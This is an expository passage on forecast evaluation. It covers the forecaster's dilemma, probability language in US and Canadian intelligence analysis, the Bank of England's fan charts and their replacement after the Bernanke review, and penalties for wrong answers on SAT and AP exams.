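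*AIFS ENS becomes operational* also lists several weaknesses. The first version had too much spread for many variables in the upper atmosphere, probably because it used starting disturbances designed for the physics-based ensemble, which makes larger errors. It was worse than that ensemble at forecasting wind near the ground. When Storm Hans brought up to 446 millimeters of rain in a day to parts of the Alps in April 2025, both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but forecast too little rain, and AIFS ENS was further off. Its coarser grid, 31 kilometers against 9, is a likely reason. AIFS still depends on ECMWF's physics-based system for its training data and starting points.

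### The forecaster's dilemma

Forecasts matter most during events like Storm Hans, but judging them mainly by such events rewards forecasters for overstating the risk. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. If reviewers look only at days when a disaster happened, the Brier score for each forecast is (1 − p)², where p is the stated probability of disaster, so forecasters always score best by stating 100 percent. Under this kind of review, Finley would have done best by warning every district of a tornado every day, whereas percent correct rewarded him for never warning.

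*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains why forecasters can safely exaggerate. If they predict a disaster that doesn't occur, nobody checks the forecast, and if the disaster does occur, they look prescient.

Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each partly predictable and partly random. One forecaster knew the predictable part and gave the correct probabilities. Another always gave the overall distribution of outcomes, the equivalent of a base rate. A third, the "extremist", also knew the predictable part but shifted every forecast upward by 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes. The last column of the table shows a weighted CRPS, which adds up Brier scores only for thresholds in the extreme range.

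| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5 percent of outcomes only | Weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probabilities | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Overall distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist did best on the extreme cases even though it was by far the worst forecaster overall. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcomes predictable enough by shrinking their random part, the forecaster with the correct probabilities did best on the extreme cases too. This kind of review is therefore most misleading for disasters that are hard to predict.

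Giving extreme outcomes extra weight, instead of ignoring the others, has the same flaw in a milder form. It encourages forecasters to exaggerate, as an audience that dislikes unexpected rain does. The weighted CRPS avoids this by weighting the thresholds used to score the forecast instead of the outcomes. It scores the probability given to an extreme event on every occasion, including the quiet ones, so a forecaster who exaggerates the risk scores worse with each false alarm.

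The weighted score is proper, but it barely separated the first two forecasters, who scored 0.018 and 0.019. In several further simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary ones at identifying the better forecast, even when the goal was to evaluate forecasts of extremes. A weather service reviewing its warnings can also select cases by forecast, such as every day its forecasters gave at least a 20 percent chance of a severe storm. That selection includes the false alarms, but the service would still need the rest of its record to find the storms that nobody expected.

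## US intelligence agencies and numerical probabilities

In March 1951, American intelligence officers reported that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay published inside the CIA in 1964, Sherman Kent recalled that a senior State Department official later asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that had approved it, said 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

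### Kent's attempt to fix the words

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give each phrase a fixed meaning. They first assigned odds to 11 phrases, but decided that the evidence in intelligence work could not support such fine distinctions. Their second version had five levels, from "almost certainly not" (about 7 percent) to "almost certain" (about 93 percent). They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled out adding an adjective to it, as in "serious possibility".

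Some colleagues liked the table, some laughed, and some fought it. Kent called the last group "poets". They accused him of giving language a bogus precision, and pointed out that many readers were poets too and would miss his exact meaning however carefully he wrote. The rules were also hard to enforce, because nobody could tell the head of the CIA that he couldn't use a phrase he had just written in. After Foster left, Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary. According to the introduction to a later release of Kent's essay, his efforts "did not prevail". A companion survey, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

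Kent thought that vagueness also protected the writer. Phrases like "serious possibility" let analysts appear to give a judgment without taking responsibility for it. Analysts also couldn't easily say that something was impossible to estimate, because their superiors would ask what they were being paid for.

Vague wording could be harmful. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan for the Bay of Pigs invasion had a "fair chance" of success. The general who wrote the report meant that the odds were poor, but Kennedy took the phrase as encouraging.

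### What Directive 203 requires

Congress intervened after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. According to the National Intelligence University, a 2004 law required reviews of whether intelligence reports properly expressed uncertainty, and Intelligence Community Directive 203 put that requirement into practice in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, issued a new version, *Analytic Standards* (2015). For statements of likelihood, analysts must use one of two sets of terms, which the table compares with Kent's:

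| Directive 203 terms | Range | Kent's nearest term |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Almost certainly not (2–12%) |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | None |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Probably not (20–40%) |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Chances about even (40–60%) |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Probable (63–87%) |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | None |
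| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain (87–99%) |

The directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from an analyst's confidence in the judgment, which depends on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that the chance of a coup is about even. To prevent confusion, analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

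The ranges lose little accuracy on average. Suppose an analyst's beliefs are spread evenly between 55 and 80 percent, and readers take "likely" to mean the midpoint, 67.5 percent. This adds an average of 0.25²/12, or about 0.005, to the Brier score. The loss can matter much more for a particular decision. The event organizer in the earlier example should rent a tent if the chance of rain is above 60 percent, but can't tell from "likely" whether it is.

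The directive requires each agency to review its reports against standards for matters such as sourcing, argument and the treatment of alternatives. Under one standard, analysts should make accurate judgments and should not avoid difficult ones for fear of being wrong. But the directive does not require anyone to score forecasts against outcomes, for example by checking whether events that analysts call "likely" happen 55 to 80 percent of the time. A consistently overconfident analyst could still pass these reviews with clear, well-sourced reports.

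### The forecasting tournament

From 2011 to 2015, the intelligence agencies' research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), funded and ran a large forecasting tournament. Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of 'Superforecasters'* quotes its aim, to "dramatically enhance the accuracy, precision, and timeliness of intelligence forecasts". Five university-based groups competed to produce the best-scoring probabilities for world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won.

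*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two seasons. The first season started with 2,246 volunteers and the second with 1,648, most of them returning. All had at least a bachelor's degree. They forecast 199 outcomes with clear deadlines, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 1, 2012, and could update their forecasts until a question closed. Pay did not depend on accuracy, but leaderboards displayed the best Brier scores, which gave forecasters a reason to care about their rank.

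The researchers randomly assigned some people to receive about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to start from base rates, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. They also assigned some people to work alone and others to online teams, where they shared information and criticized each other's reasoning. For the second season, the project put the top 2 percent of first-season forecasters, 60 people it called superforecasters, in five elite teams.

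The table gives second-season results for questions that stayed open for at least a month. The project used Brier's original scale, so the scores here are halved to match the modern one.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
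| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Always answering 50 percent on a yes-or-no question scores 0.25, so untrained people working alone did only slightly better in the first week. In the middle two weeks, training alone lowered their score by 8 percent, teamwork alone by 18 percent, and the two together by 28 percent. The superforecasters' score was 51 percent lower. People chose which questions to answer, so these averages are not exactly comparable, but training and teamwork still had clear effects after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for this. Both improved calibration and resolution.

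The effect of selecting top forecasters is harder to interpret. The superforecasters' results did not fall back toward the average in the second season, as they should have if their first-season success had been mainly luck. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), covering 743 participants and more than 150,000 forecasts, also found that skill was consistent over time. But the project put all its top forecasters in elite teams, so nobody knows how well they would have done in ordinary ones. They also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for people in ordinary teams.

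These volunteers were not intelligence analysts, and many accounts overstate what the tournament showed about analysts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of such studies, calls it a misconception that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent. The claim is based on a result about the project's best method of combining many people's forecasts.

### Scoring real intelligence forecasts in Canada

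*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) provides more direct evidence about analysts. The study scored forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government from March 2005 to December 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave forecasts a number from 0 to 10, such as "very unlikely [1/10]", but these numbers did not appear in the finished reports.

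Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts with clear outcomes. The Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always stating the base rate, so the skill score was 1 − 0.074/0.240 = 0.69. Resolution, which they call discrimination, was 0.182 out of a possible 0.240. The forecasts were on the correct side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases.

The main flaw in the forecasts was underconfidence. Events that analysts called fairly likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they called fairly unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes found that the best correction was to raise the odds to the power of 2.2, which changes a forecast of 75 percent (odds of 3 to 1) to about 92 percent (11 to 1). When they rounded the corrected forecasts to values the analysts already used, the typical gap between forecast and observed frequency fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

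That improvement is probably overstated, because the correction was fitted and tested on the same forecasts. The correction also turned "9 out of 10" into certainty, which few agencies would want to publish. Readers who had learned to adjust for cautious analysts would need to stop doing so, as with The Weather Channel's biased rain forecasts.

Mandel and Barnes suspect that analysts were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to skeptical managers and officials. Analysts were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy, which fits this explanation. If they are right, accountability to readers led to good forecasts and fairly harmless hedging without any routine scoring.

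*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by the same researchers, found no evidence that easy questions were the main reason for the good scores. It examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 used verbal probabilities that the researchers could translate into numbers. These verbal forecasts were also well calibrated, with good discrimination and some underconfidence, so agencies can score forecasts made in words if the words have agreed meanings.

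Scoring would still be slow to help individual analysts. The 15 Canadians averaged about 100 scored forecasts each over nearly seven years. As the earlier rain example showed, measuring calibration to within 10 points at a single probability can take more than 90 forecasts at that probability. Intelligence agencies could learn a whole unit's habits much sooner.

### Why the internal prediction market closed

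American agencies also produced numerical forecasts through a prediction market, which they opened on their classified network in 2010. Staff used points to trade shares that paid out if an event happened. If a share would pay 100 points, a price of 60 implied a 60 percent chance. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports cited the forecasts.

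The market had no permanent sponsor. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the most authoritative estimates, ran it for a time and then returned it to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that their job was research, not running an established system, and funding ended in 2020. The tournament's methods had even less effect on reports. The Good Judgment Project's training reached analysts, but nobody Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to use forecasts like the project's in a finished report.

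Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about these programs. Fifteen pointed to bureaucratic incentives, 14 to a lack of interest among decision-makers, and 12 to doubts or ignorance about the forecasts' accuracy. Only two mentioned difficulty of use, and only two mentioned a lack of transparency.

Fear of blame was a major part of the incentive problem. One interviewee thought middle managers would worry about the forecasts because "it would create accounts of where they were inaccurate". Another analyst had ignored the market because he thought its users were bored colleagues without real jobs. Many interviewees thought a senior champion could change this, for example by asking to see the forecasts or including some in the President's daily briefing.

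These figures are a rough guide to the obstacles. The researchers found most interviewees through forecasting projects or their own research contacts. They also inferred the obstacles from answers to a question about how to make new programs last, so they counted someone who suggested finding a champion as citing a lack of interest.

Vague forecasts were another obstacle. To compare the market with intelligence reports, researchers took 99 questions from 41 reports and usually had to make their wording more precise. In an invented example, they turned a warning that a country was "more at risk of widespread internal violence" into a question about a clash killing at least 100 people in a week. Experienced analysts then read the reports and estimated the probability they implied for each question. Two or more analysts answered 83 of the questions, and on 22 of these their estimates differed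 by at least 50 percentage points. Kent had found a 60-point gap among the people who wrote the 1951 estimate.

The market's forecasts were more accurate than the probabilities that readers took from the reports. But a published reply, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, pointed out that the same readers' personal forecasts were as accurate as the market's. The readers' interpretations of the reports also closely matched their own opinions. The comparison may therefore reflect the difficulty of extracting a probability from prose more than the report writers' forecasting ability. Policymakers who read the reports face the same difficulty.

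### The case for words

Some officials had better reasons than fear of blame to prefer verbal judgments. One told Samotin and colleagues that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether a risk is 20 or 40 percent. That is true when acting is worthwhile at both probabilities or at neither. But if protection costs 30 percent of the loss it would prevent, a policymaker should act at 40 percent but not at 20.

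Another official complained that forecasting programs chose questions because their answers were measurable, which made analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". For example, one tournament question asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The answer became yes in December, when a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, but the killing had little to do with the risk of war that presumably made the question interesting.

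Written reasoning can also help readers in ways a number alone can't. In the comparison with the market, readers moved their own estimates away from a report's forecast 37 times. In 32 of those cases they became more accurate, apparently because they had learned something from the analysis while rejecting its conclusion. This is a small part of the data, but it supports publishing the reasoning, and it isn't an argument against adding a probability.

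*Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst's article in The Cipher Brief, proposes replacing Directive 203's seven probability categories with four. Of the thousands of assessments the analyst wrote or edited, only a tiny share used the directive's framework. Analysts usually wrote "likely" or "unlikely", and often did their best work in a quick email or phone call. The article also argues that nobody can predict human behavior to within five percentage points. This exaggerates the precision the directive demands, because most of the directive's ranges are 10 to 25 points wide. Still, four categories that analysts used consistently would be more informative than seven they ignored. The proposal uses "possible" for 30 to 50 percent, a use of the word that Kent tried to prevent.

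### The position in 2025 and 2026

The directive's table and reviews remain the official approach, and later amendments added annual training in the standards. Advocates are still pressing ODNI to go further. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo published by the Federation of American Scientists in December 2024, urges ODNI to use crowd forecasting.

*From Outside View to Intelligence Estimate* (Jackisch, November 2026) proposes a rule for producing a single probability. Jackisch works at the Methodology Lab of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. Analysts would start from the base rate and move toward their own judgment of the case, going further when their evidence and expertise are stronger. This would give customers one usable number, but an agency would still need to record outcomes to find out whether the rule improved its forecasts.

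In the United States, the political risks of candor have become a more immediate concern. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that analysts are learning from firings and revoked security clearances that they can keep their jobs only by staying silent. A proper scoring rule makes honest forecasting the best strategy only for analysts who care mainly about their score. An analyst who expects to be fired for an unwelcome forecast has a much stronger reason to hedge.

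ODNI, the most obvious sponsor for routine scoring, is also in a weak position. In October 2026, *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (Intelligence Online) reported that ODNI's head of analysis, Trent Maul, was gaining responsibilities while the office was losing influence. Its relations with the CIA and the White House had remained tense since the contested tenure of its former director, Tulsi Gabbard.

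## The Bank of England's fan charts

For more than 25 years, the Bank of England published numerical probabilities for its inflation forecasts, whereas American intelligence agencies mostly avoided putting numbers on their judgments. The Bank's staff compared the forecasts with actual inflation, but nobody's standing depended on whether the probabilities were accurate.

Britain adopted an inflation target in 1992. Interest rates take time to affect prices, so policymakers needed to look ahead. In February 1993 the Bank began publishing its inflation forecast as a line with a shaded band around it. The band extended on each side by the average size of the errors over the previous ten years, so inflation should have landed inside it slightly more than half the time. *The Inflation Report projections* (1998), by the Bank economists Britton, Fisher and Whitley, explains that the chart encouraged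 readers to concentrate on the line, and that many mistook the edges of the band for upper and lower limits. In February 1996 the Bank replaced it with the fan chart, in which bands of red grow paler away from the most likely path and widen over the forecast period.

### How the charts worked

For each future quarter, three numbers determined the bands:

- The central value was the single most likely rate of inflation, which statisticians call the mode.
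- The width expressed how uncertain the forecast was. The Bank started from its errors over the previous ten years and adjusted the width if the future looked more or less uncertain than that.
- The skew expressed whether the risks were greater on one side. The Bank measured it as the mean of the distribution minus the mode.

From 1997 the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, settled these numbers in meetings with Bank staff. To set the skew, staff reran the forecast with a different assumption about some risk, and the committee decided how likely that alternative was. In 1997, for example, several building societies became banks and their customers received windfalls. The Bank expected people to spend little of the money in the first year, but thought spending was more likely to exceed this forecast than fall short of it. If an alternative assumption would raise inflation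 by 0.5 percentage points and has a 20 percent chance of being right, it adds 0.1 points to the mean.

The Bank then joined halves of two bell curves at the mode, *m*, with a standard deviation of σ₁ below it and σ₂ above it. Each band runs from:

m − kσ₁ to m + kσ₂

Here *k* is about 0.13 for the darkest band, which has a 10 percent chance of containing the outcome, 0.67 for the central 50 percent, and 1.64 for 90 percent, where the shading stops. Wallis (2004), in *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties*, lists the values behind 22 forecasts for one year ahead. Two of them give these bands:

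| Inflation one year ahead | Forecast of August 1997 | Forecast of May 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely value | 1.99% | 2.05% |
| Mean | 2.20% | 2.05% |
| Standard deviation | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Darkest band (10% chance) | 1.91–2.11% | 1.98–2.12% |
| Central 50% | 1.55–2.61% | 1.70–2.40% |
| Whole fan (90% chance) | 0.92–3.50% | 1.19–2.91% |
| Outcome | 2.55% | 2.90% |

The 2002 forecast was symmetric. In 1997 the committee thought the risks were mainly upward, so σ₂ was about 0.92 and σ₁ about 0.65. The chance that inflation would exceed the most likely value was therefore 0.92/(0.92 + 0.65), or about 58 percent. Inflation should land outside the whole fan one time in ten, and it very nearly did for the 2002 forecast.

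Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected to centering the chart on the mode. The mode is the best single forecast only under an all-or-nothing rule. Such a rule, like percent correct, is flawed because it treats every miss as equally bad, however large.

### Testing the width

If a fan chart is calibrated, half of the outcomes should fall in its central 50 percent band. Wallis found that 15 of 22 did for forecasts one year ahead. The fans were too wide, with an average standard deviation of 0.59 percentage points, compared with 0.42 for the actual errors. They were centered well, with the mean forecast off by only 0.01 points on average.

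Charts for the current quarter were about the right width until November 2001, when the committee raised their standard deviation from 0.17 to 0.30. The committee cited volatile monthly inflation, but Wallis points out that the charts showed three-month averages. His earlier evaluation, *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts* (2003), had also found that the charts "fan out too quickly".

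The Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* (2005) added forecasts for two years ahead and for economic growth:

| Forecast | Number tested | Outcomes in the central 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, one year ahead | 24 | 15 (63%) |
| Inflation, two years ahead | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Growth, one year ahead | 25 | 13 (52%) |
| Growth, two years ahead | 21 | 15 (71%) |

According to the Bank, Clements (2004) and Mitchell and Hall (2005) had also noticed that outcomes two years ahead fell too close to the center. The growth charts, by contrast, were too narrow for the quarters just ahead, mainly because statisticians later revised the growth figures.

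These samples are weaker evidence than they look because the forecasts overlap. If the 22 forecasts were independent, a calibrated chart would put at least 15 outcomes in the central half about 7 percent of the time, and at least 18 only 0.2 percent of the time. The 22 forecasts for two years ahead actually cover only about three separate two-year periods, so one long calm spell can put many outcomes near the center.

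Unlike a weather forecaster, the committee could also influence the outcome, by changing interest rates if inflation began to drift from its target. The charts were based on a given path for interest rates, so they left out this response, which would tend to bring outcomes closer to the center two years ahead.

Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research began publishing inflation probabilities in the same month as the Bank, and it too made its distributions too wide. All seven of the year-ahead outcomes that Wallis checked fell in the central half of the institute's distributions. He said both institutions had based the widths on forecast errors from too far back, when inflation had been less stable.

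The skew added little to the forecasts. In Wallis's table, the committee judged the risks to be greater on one side in 17 of its 22 year-ahead forecasts. Inflation fell on that side of the most likely value in 8 of those 17, about as often as expected by chance. Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld (2012) also questioned the accuracy of the Bank's judgments about skew, according to *Methods for gauging uncertainty* (2017).

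The inflation charts look better over a longer period. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found them relatively well calibrated, and the growth charts less so. Statistical models did better than the charts in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes.

### What followed from a poor result

From 1999 the Bank published a yearly assessment of its forecasts, and in August 2005 it widened the growth charts for the quarters just ahead. It was slower to narrow the inflation charts. In August 2000 it acknowledged that outcomes had tended to fall near the center, but according to Wallis it left its measure of uncertainty unchanged.

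The inflation chart narrowed by almost half between 1998 and 2005, largely because calmer years had replaced turbulent ones in the ten-year record. The Bank of England still saw no compelling evidence that the earlier charts should have been narrower. It did not know whether the calm would last, and it argued that the committee could be right to include a risk that never materialized.

The financial crisis made that caution look wiser. Kate Barker, a committee member from 2001 to 2010, writes in Aikman and Barwell's collection *The Bernanke Review* (2024) that the crisis produced outcomes the charts had shown as relatively unlikely. But she also recalls that the committee widened the charts during the crisis, and that in her time it never seemed appropriate to say members were less uncertain than usual. Britton and colleagues had warned in 1998 that forecasters are always tempted to think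 that the present is unusually uncertain.

The committee could not correct this habit quickly because it made four forecasts a year and waited up to two years for the outcomes. Forecasters at the weather stations in the 1965–66 trial, by contrast, made four forecasts a day and received their scores every month.

The feedback also had no clear recipient. Members voted individually on interest rates and had to answer for their votes, but they shared one fan chart. Members who thought the fan was too wide had no separate forecasts that could later show they were right, and they faced no penalty if they pushed for a wider one.

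A proper score would have removed some of this ambiguity, but it would have penalized the extra width only lightly. Suppose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.42 points. A forecaster who states 0.59 instead has an expected CRPS, the score for a whole range of outcomes, of 0.245 rather than 0.237, which is about 3 percent worse. Members would have needed a long record to detect such a small difference, and some reason to care about it.

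The Bank published the uncertainty in its forecasts and checked it against outcomes, as a weather service does, but it did not reward anyone for getting that uncertainty right, which a weather service also does.

### Bernanke's case against the charts

Inflation reached 11.1 percent in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above forecasts made in mid-2021, according to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). In July 2023 the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), found that other central banks' forecasts had worsened by a similar amount. He nevertheless recommended that the Bank eliminate the fan charts.

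His first reason was how the committee made the charts. Past errors were a defensible starting point, but he found little or no data or quantitative analysis behind the adjustments to width and skew, so they conveyed "a false sense of precision". The committee also did not adjust the inflation, growth and unemployment charts together, although a shock to one usually affects the others. Adjusting them together properly would have taken hundreds of simulations for each forecast, which he considered impractical.

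His second reason was that few people used the fan charts. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed thought the charts communicated little, and the media rarely showed them. Rain forecasts, by contrast, reached a large public that often misunderstood what event the percentage described.

Neither reason depends on how often outcomes fell inside the bands. Bernanke wanted the Bank to publish its past errors, describe the risks in words, and publish alternative scenarios. These show what would happen under different assumptions, such as higher energy prices or a different path for interest rates. Policymakers can use scenarios to explain why they worry about a particular risk and how they might respond, whereas a fan chart merges every risk into one set of bands.

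### What critics said in the charts' defense

David Aikman, a former Bank economist, pointed out in the collection he edited with Barwell that people could at least check over long periods whether outcomes matched a fan chart's bands. He saw no clear way to do the same for scenarios. If the Bank publishes a path for inflation that assumes oil prices will double, and they don't, the path is neither right nor wrong. If the Bank gives the scenario no probability, nobody can say it exaggerated the risk either.

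Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, thought choosing scenarios would be "even more ad hoc" than the charts, because there is a huge number of possible ones. He also blamed the public and the media for neglecting the charts, and expected them to neglect scenarios too and keep looking at the central forecast.

Richard Barwell objected that interest rates should depend on the whole range of outcomes, weighted by probability, and that a few scenarios can't show the average of that range. He agreed that its width and skew were hard to estimate, but thought the Bank should put more work into them, because doing so forced the committee to consider what mattered. Michael Grady, who once produced the Bank's forecasts, called dropping the charts "a retrograde step". He suggested that staff tell the committee how likely they thought each scenario was, which would restore some of the missing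 information.

Barker was less attached to the charts and thought they had probably outlived their time in their existing form. She also thought a very wide fan could make less informed readers think the Bank didn't know what it was doing.

A central bank has a further reason to worry about such impressions, because people's expectations of inflation affect the prices and wages they set. *Uncertainty Communication* describes a trade-off in which stating uncertainty may reduce the forecast's influence on expectations at first but protect the bank's credibility when it later makes mistakes. Recent studies have documented the initial loss of influence, but there is little direct evidence of the later benefit.

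### What the Bank publishes instead

When the Bank released Bernanke's review in April 2024, it committed to acting on all 12 of his recommendations. The forecast it publishes used to be the committee's "best collective judgement", a phrase that Bernanke noted was undefined. The forecast now starts as a staff proposal, and a majority of the committee has to agree only that it is a reasonable baseline.

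The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report February 2026* (2026) contained a central projection and scenarios. In April the Bank dropped the central projection because of uncertainty caused by the Iran war and published three scenarios instead, as Reuters (2026) reported. In the mildest scenario, inflation peaked at a little over 3.5 percent at the end of the year. The central projection returned in the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* (2026), again alongside scenarios.

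Between the April and July reports, committee member Alan Taylor (2026) discussed these changes in *Central reservations*. He noted that none of the April scenarios represented the best guess of either the staff or the committee. He treated the fan chart as part of the Bank's past framework, but praised it for showing a range of plausible outcomes and the balance of risks. He thought its reputation had suffered mainly because the central forecast and skew that went into it were sometimes wrong. He said scenarios "cannot provide a baseline probability distribution". The National Institute still uses fan charts, and NIESR (2026) printed one in its winter outlook with a discussion of how forecasters can best communicate uncertainty.

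The Bank has begun to examine its central forecasts more thoroughly. Its first *Forecast Evaluation Report*, published in January 2026 with the underlying code, measures the size of their errors and tests whether they were biased and made efficient use of the information available at the time. None of the alternatives it considered, including a survey of outside forecasters, would have been more accurate over the past decade, although the Bank had overpredicted unemployment since 2015. These tests can show whether forecasts are persistently too high or too low, but they don't measure how well the Bank judges its own uncertainty.

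## Exams that penalised wrong answers, and why some stopped

The College Board, which runs the SAT, a US college entrance test, used to penalise wrong answers, and students planned their test-taking around the penalty. This was almost the opposite of the problem with the Bank of England's fan charts, which the Bank withdrew partly because few people used them. The College Board dropped the penalty in 2011 from its Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which test high school students on college-level courses, and in 2016 from the SAT.

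### How formula scoring works

The College Board's method, called formula scoring, cancels the average gain from blind guessing. On a question with *k* choices, a correct answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 1/(k − 1) of a point. A student who picks at random has a 1/k chance of being right, and therefore expects:

1/k − ((k − 1)/k) × 1/(k − 1) = 1/k − 1/k = 0

With five choices the penalty is a quarter of a point. A student who can rule out some of the choices does better than zero by guessing among the rest:

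| Choices ruled out | Chance of being right | Expected points from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | +0.06 |
| 2 | 33% | +0.17 |
| 3 | 50% | +0.38 |

Ruling out one choice is enough to make a guess worthwhile, as Atwater and Saygin (2020) note in a study of Turkey's admissions test. According to Inside Higher Ed, SAT students still played "strategy games" over whether they had eliminated enough choices to guess.

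By the abstention rule described earlier, a quarter-point penalty makes answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 20 percent. The most plausible of five choices always has at least that chance, so students who care only about their average score never gain by leaving a question blank. If all five choices seem equally likely, formula scoring ensures that they lose nothing on average by leaving it blank.

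The main argument for penalties, set out on VoxEU, is that guessing adds noise to scores. A student who guesses blindly on 40 five-choice questions gets 8 right on average but could easily get anywhere from 3 to 13. Formula scoring reduces this noise only if it leads students to skip questions. If everyone answers all N questions, a student with R correct answers scores R − (N − R)/4, or 1.25R − 0.25N, which ranks students in the same order as the number of correct answers.

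Some students are more willing to guess than others. Suppose a student can rule out one choice on each of 20 questions. Guessing on all of them gains 1.25 points on average, but carries a 23 percent chance of scoring lower than leaving them blank. A cautious student might reasonably leave them blank, and would then usually score lower than a bolder student who knows just as much.

### Why the College Board dropped the penalty

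On August 16, 2010, the College Board announced that it would stop deducting points for wrong answers on AP exams, according to Nicholson's school newspaper article, *College Board changes scoring of AP exams*. Until then, students had lost a third of a point for a wrong answer on questions with four choices and a quarter of a point on questions with five, according to El Estoque, another school newspaper. In a 2010 replacement scoring sheet for an old practice exam, the College Board said the deductions would end with the May 2011 exams.

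The official reason for dropping the penalty was administrative. The announcement, which Diamond Bar High School in California reproduced in *Changes In Advanced Placement Exams Announced*, accepted as valid both formula scoring and "rights scoring", which counts only correct answers. But AP was expanding worldwide and needed more versions of each exam. Its heavily weighted written sections already required special procedures to keep those versions equally difficult, and rights scoring made the procedures simpler. The College Board said the exams would not become easier or harder, because it based the number of points needed for each grade on how well college students did in trials of the questions.

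In March 2014, the College Board announced that the SAT would drop its penalty for wrong answers in 2016, as Time's *The SAT Gets a Makeover* reported. The board wanted to discourage "extraneous test-taking strategies" and let students give their best answer to every question without fear of a deduction, according to Education Week (2014). It also cut the number of choices per question from five to four because its research had found that the fifth choice added little to what the questions measured.

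This reason has some merit. Guessing was almost always worthwhile, so the penalty partly tested whether students knew that, and those who didn't lost points for something unrelated to reading or mathematics. The drawback is that a blind guess on the new SAT earns a quarter of a point on average, while honestly leaving the question blank still earns nothing.

### Who loses points by skipping

Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, tested whether penalties for wrong answers put women at a disadvantage. She gave 406 men and women in the Boston area practice questions from the SAT's history subject tests, and varied whether wrong answers carried a penalty. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but women answered significantly fewer than men when there was one. Baldiga found no difference between men and women in knowledge of the material or confidence,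 and differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half of the gap.

A much larger experiment, reported in *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls* (Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 2018), measured how much skipping questions lowered scores. About 10,000 participants took a mathematics test. On half of the questions, blanks and wrong answers both scored 0. On the other half, a wrong answer still scored 0 but a blank earned 1 point, which discourages guessing in the same way as a penalty.

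Women left more questions blank than men in both halves. The gap was 0.17 standard deviations when blanks earned nothing, and it grew by 0.14 when blanks earned a point. Rewarding blanks lowered women's scores by about 0.05 standard deviations, or about 10 places in the ranking. Iriberri and Rey-Biel attribute the gap mainly to risk aversion, giving it a larger role than Baldiga did, and recommend giving blanks and wrong answers the same score.

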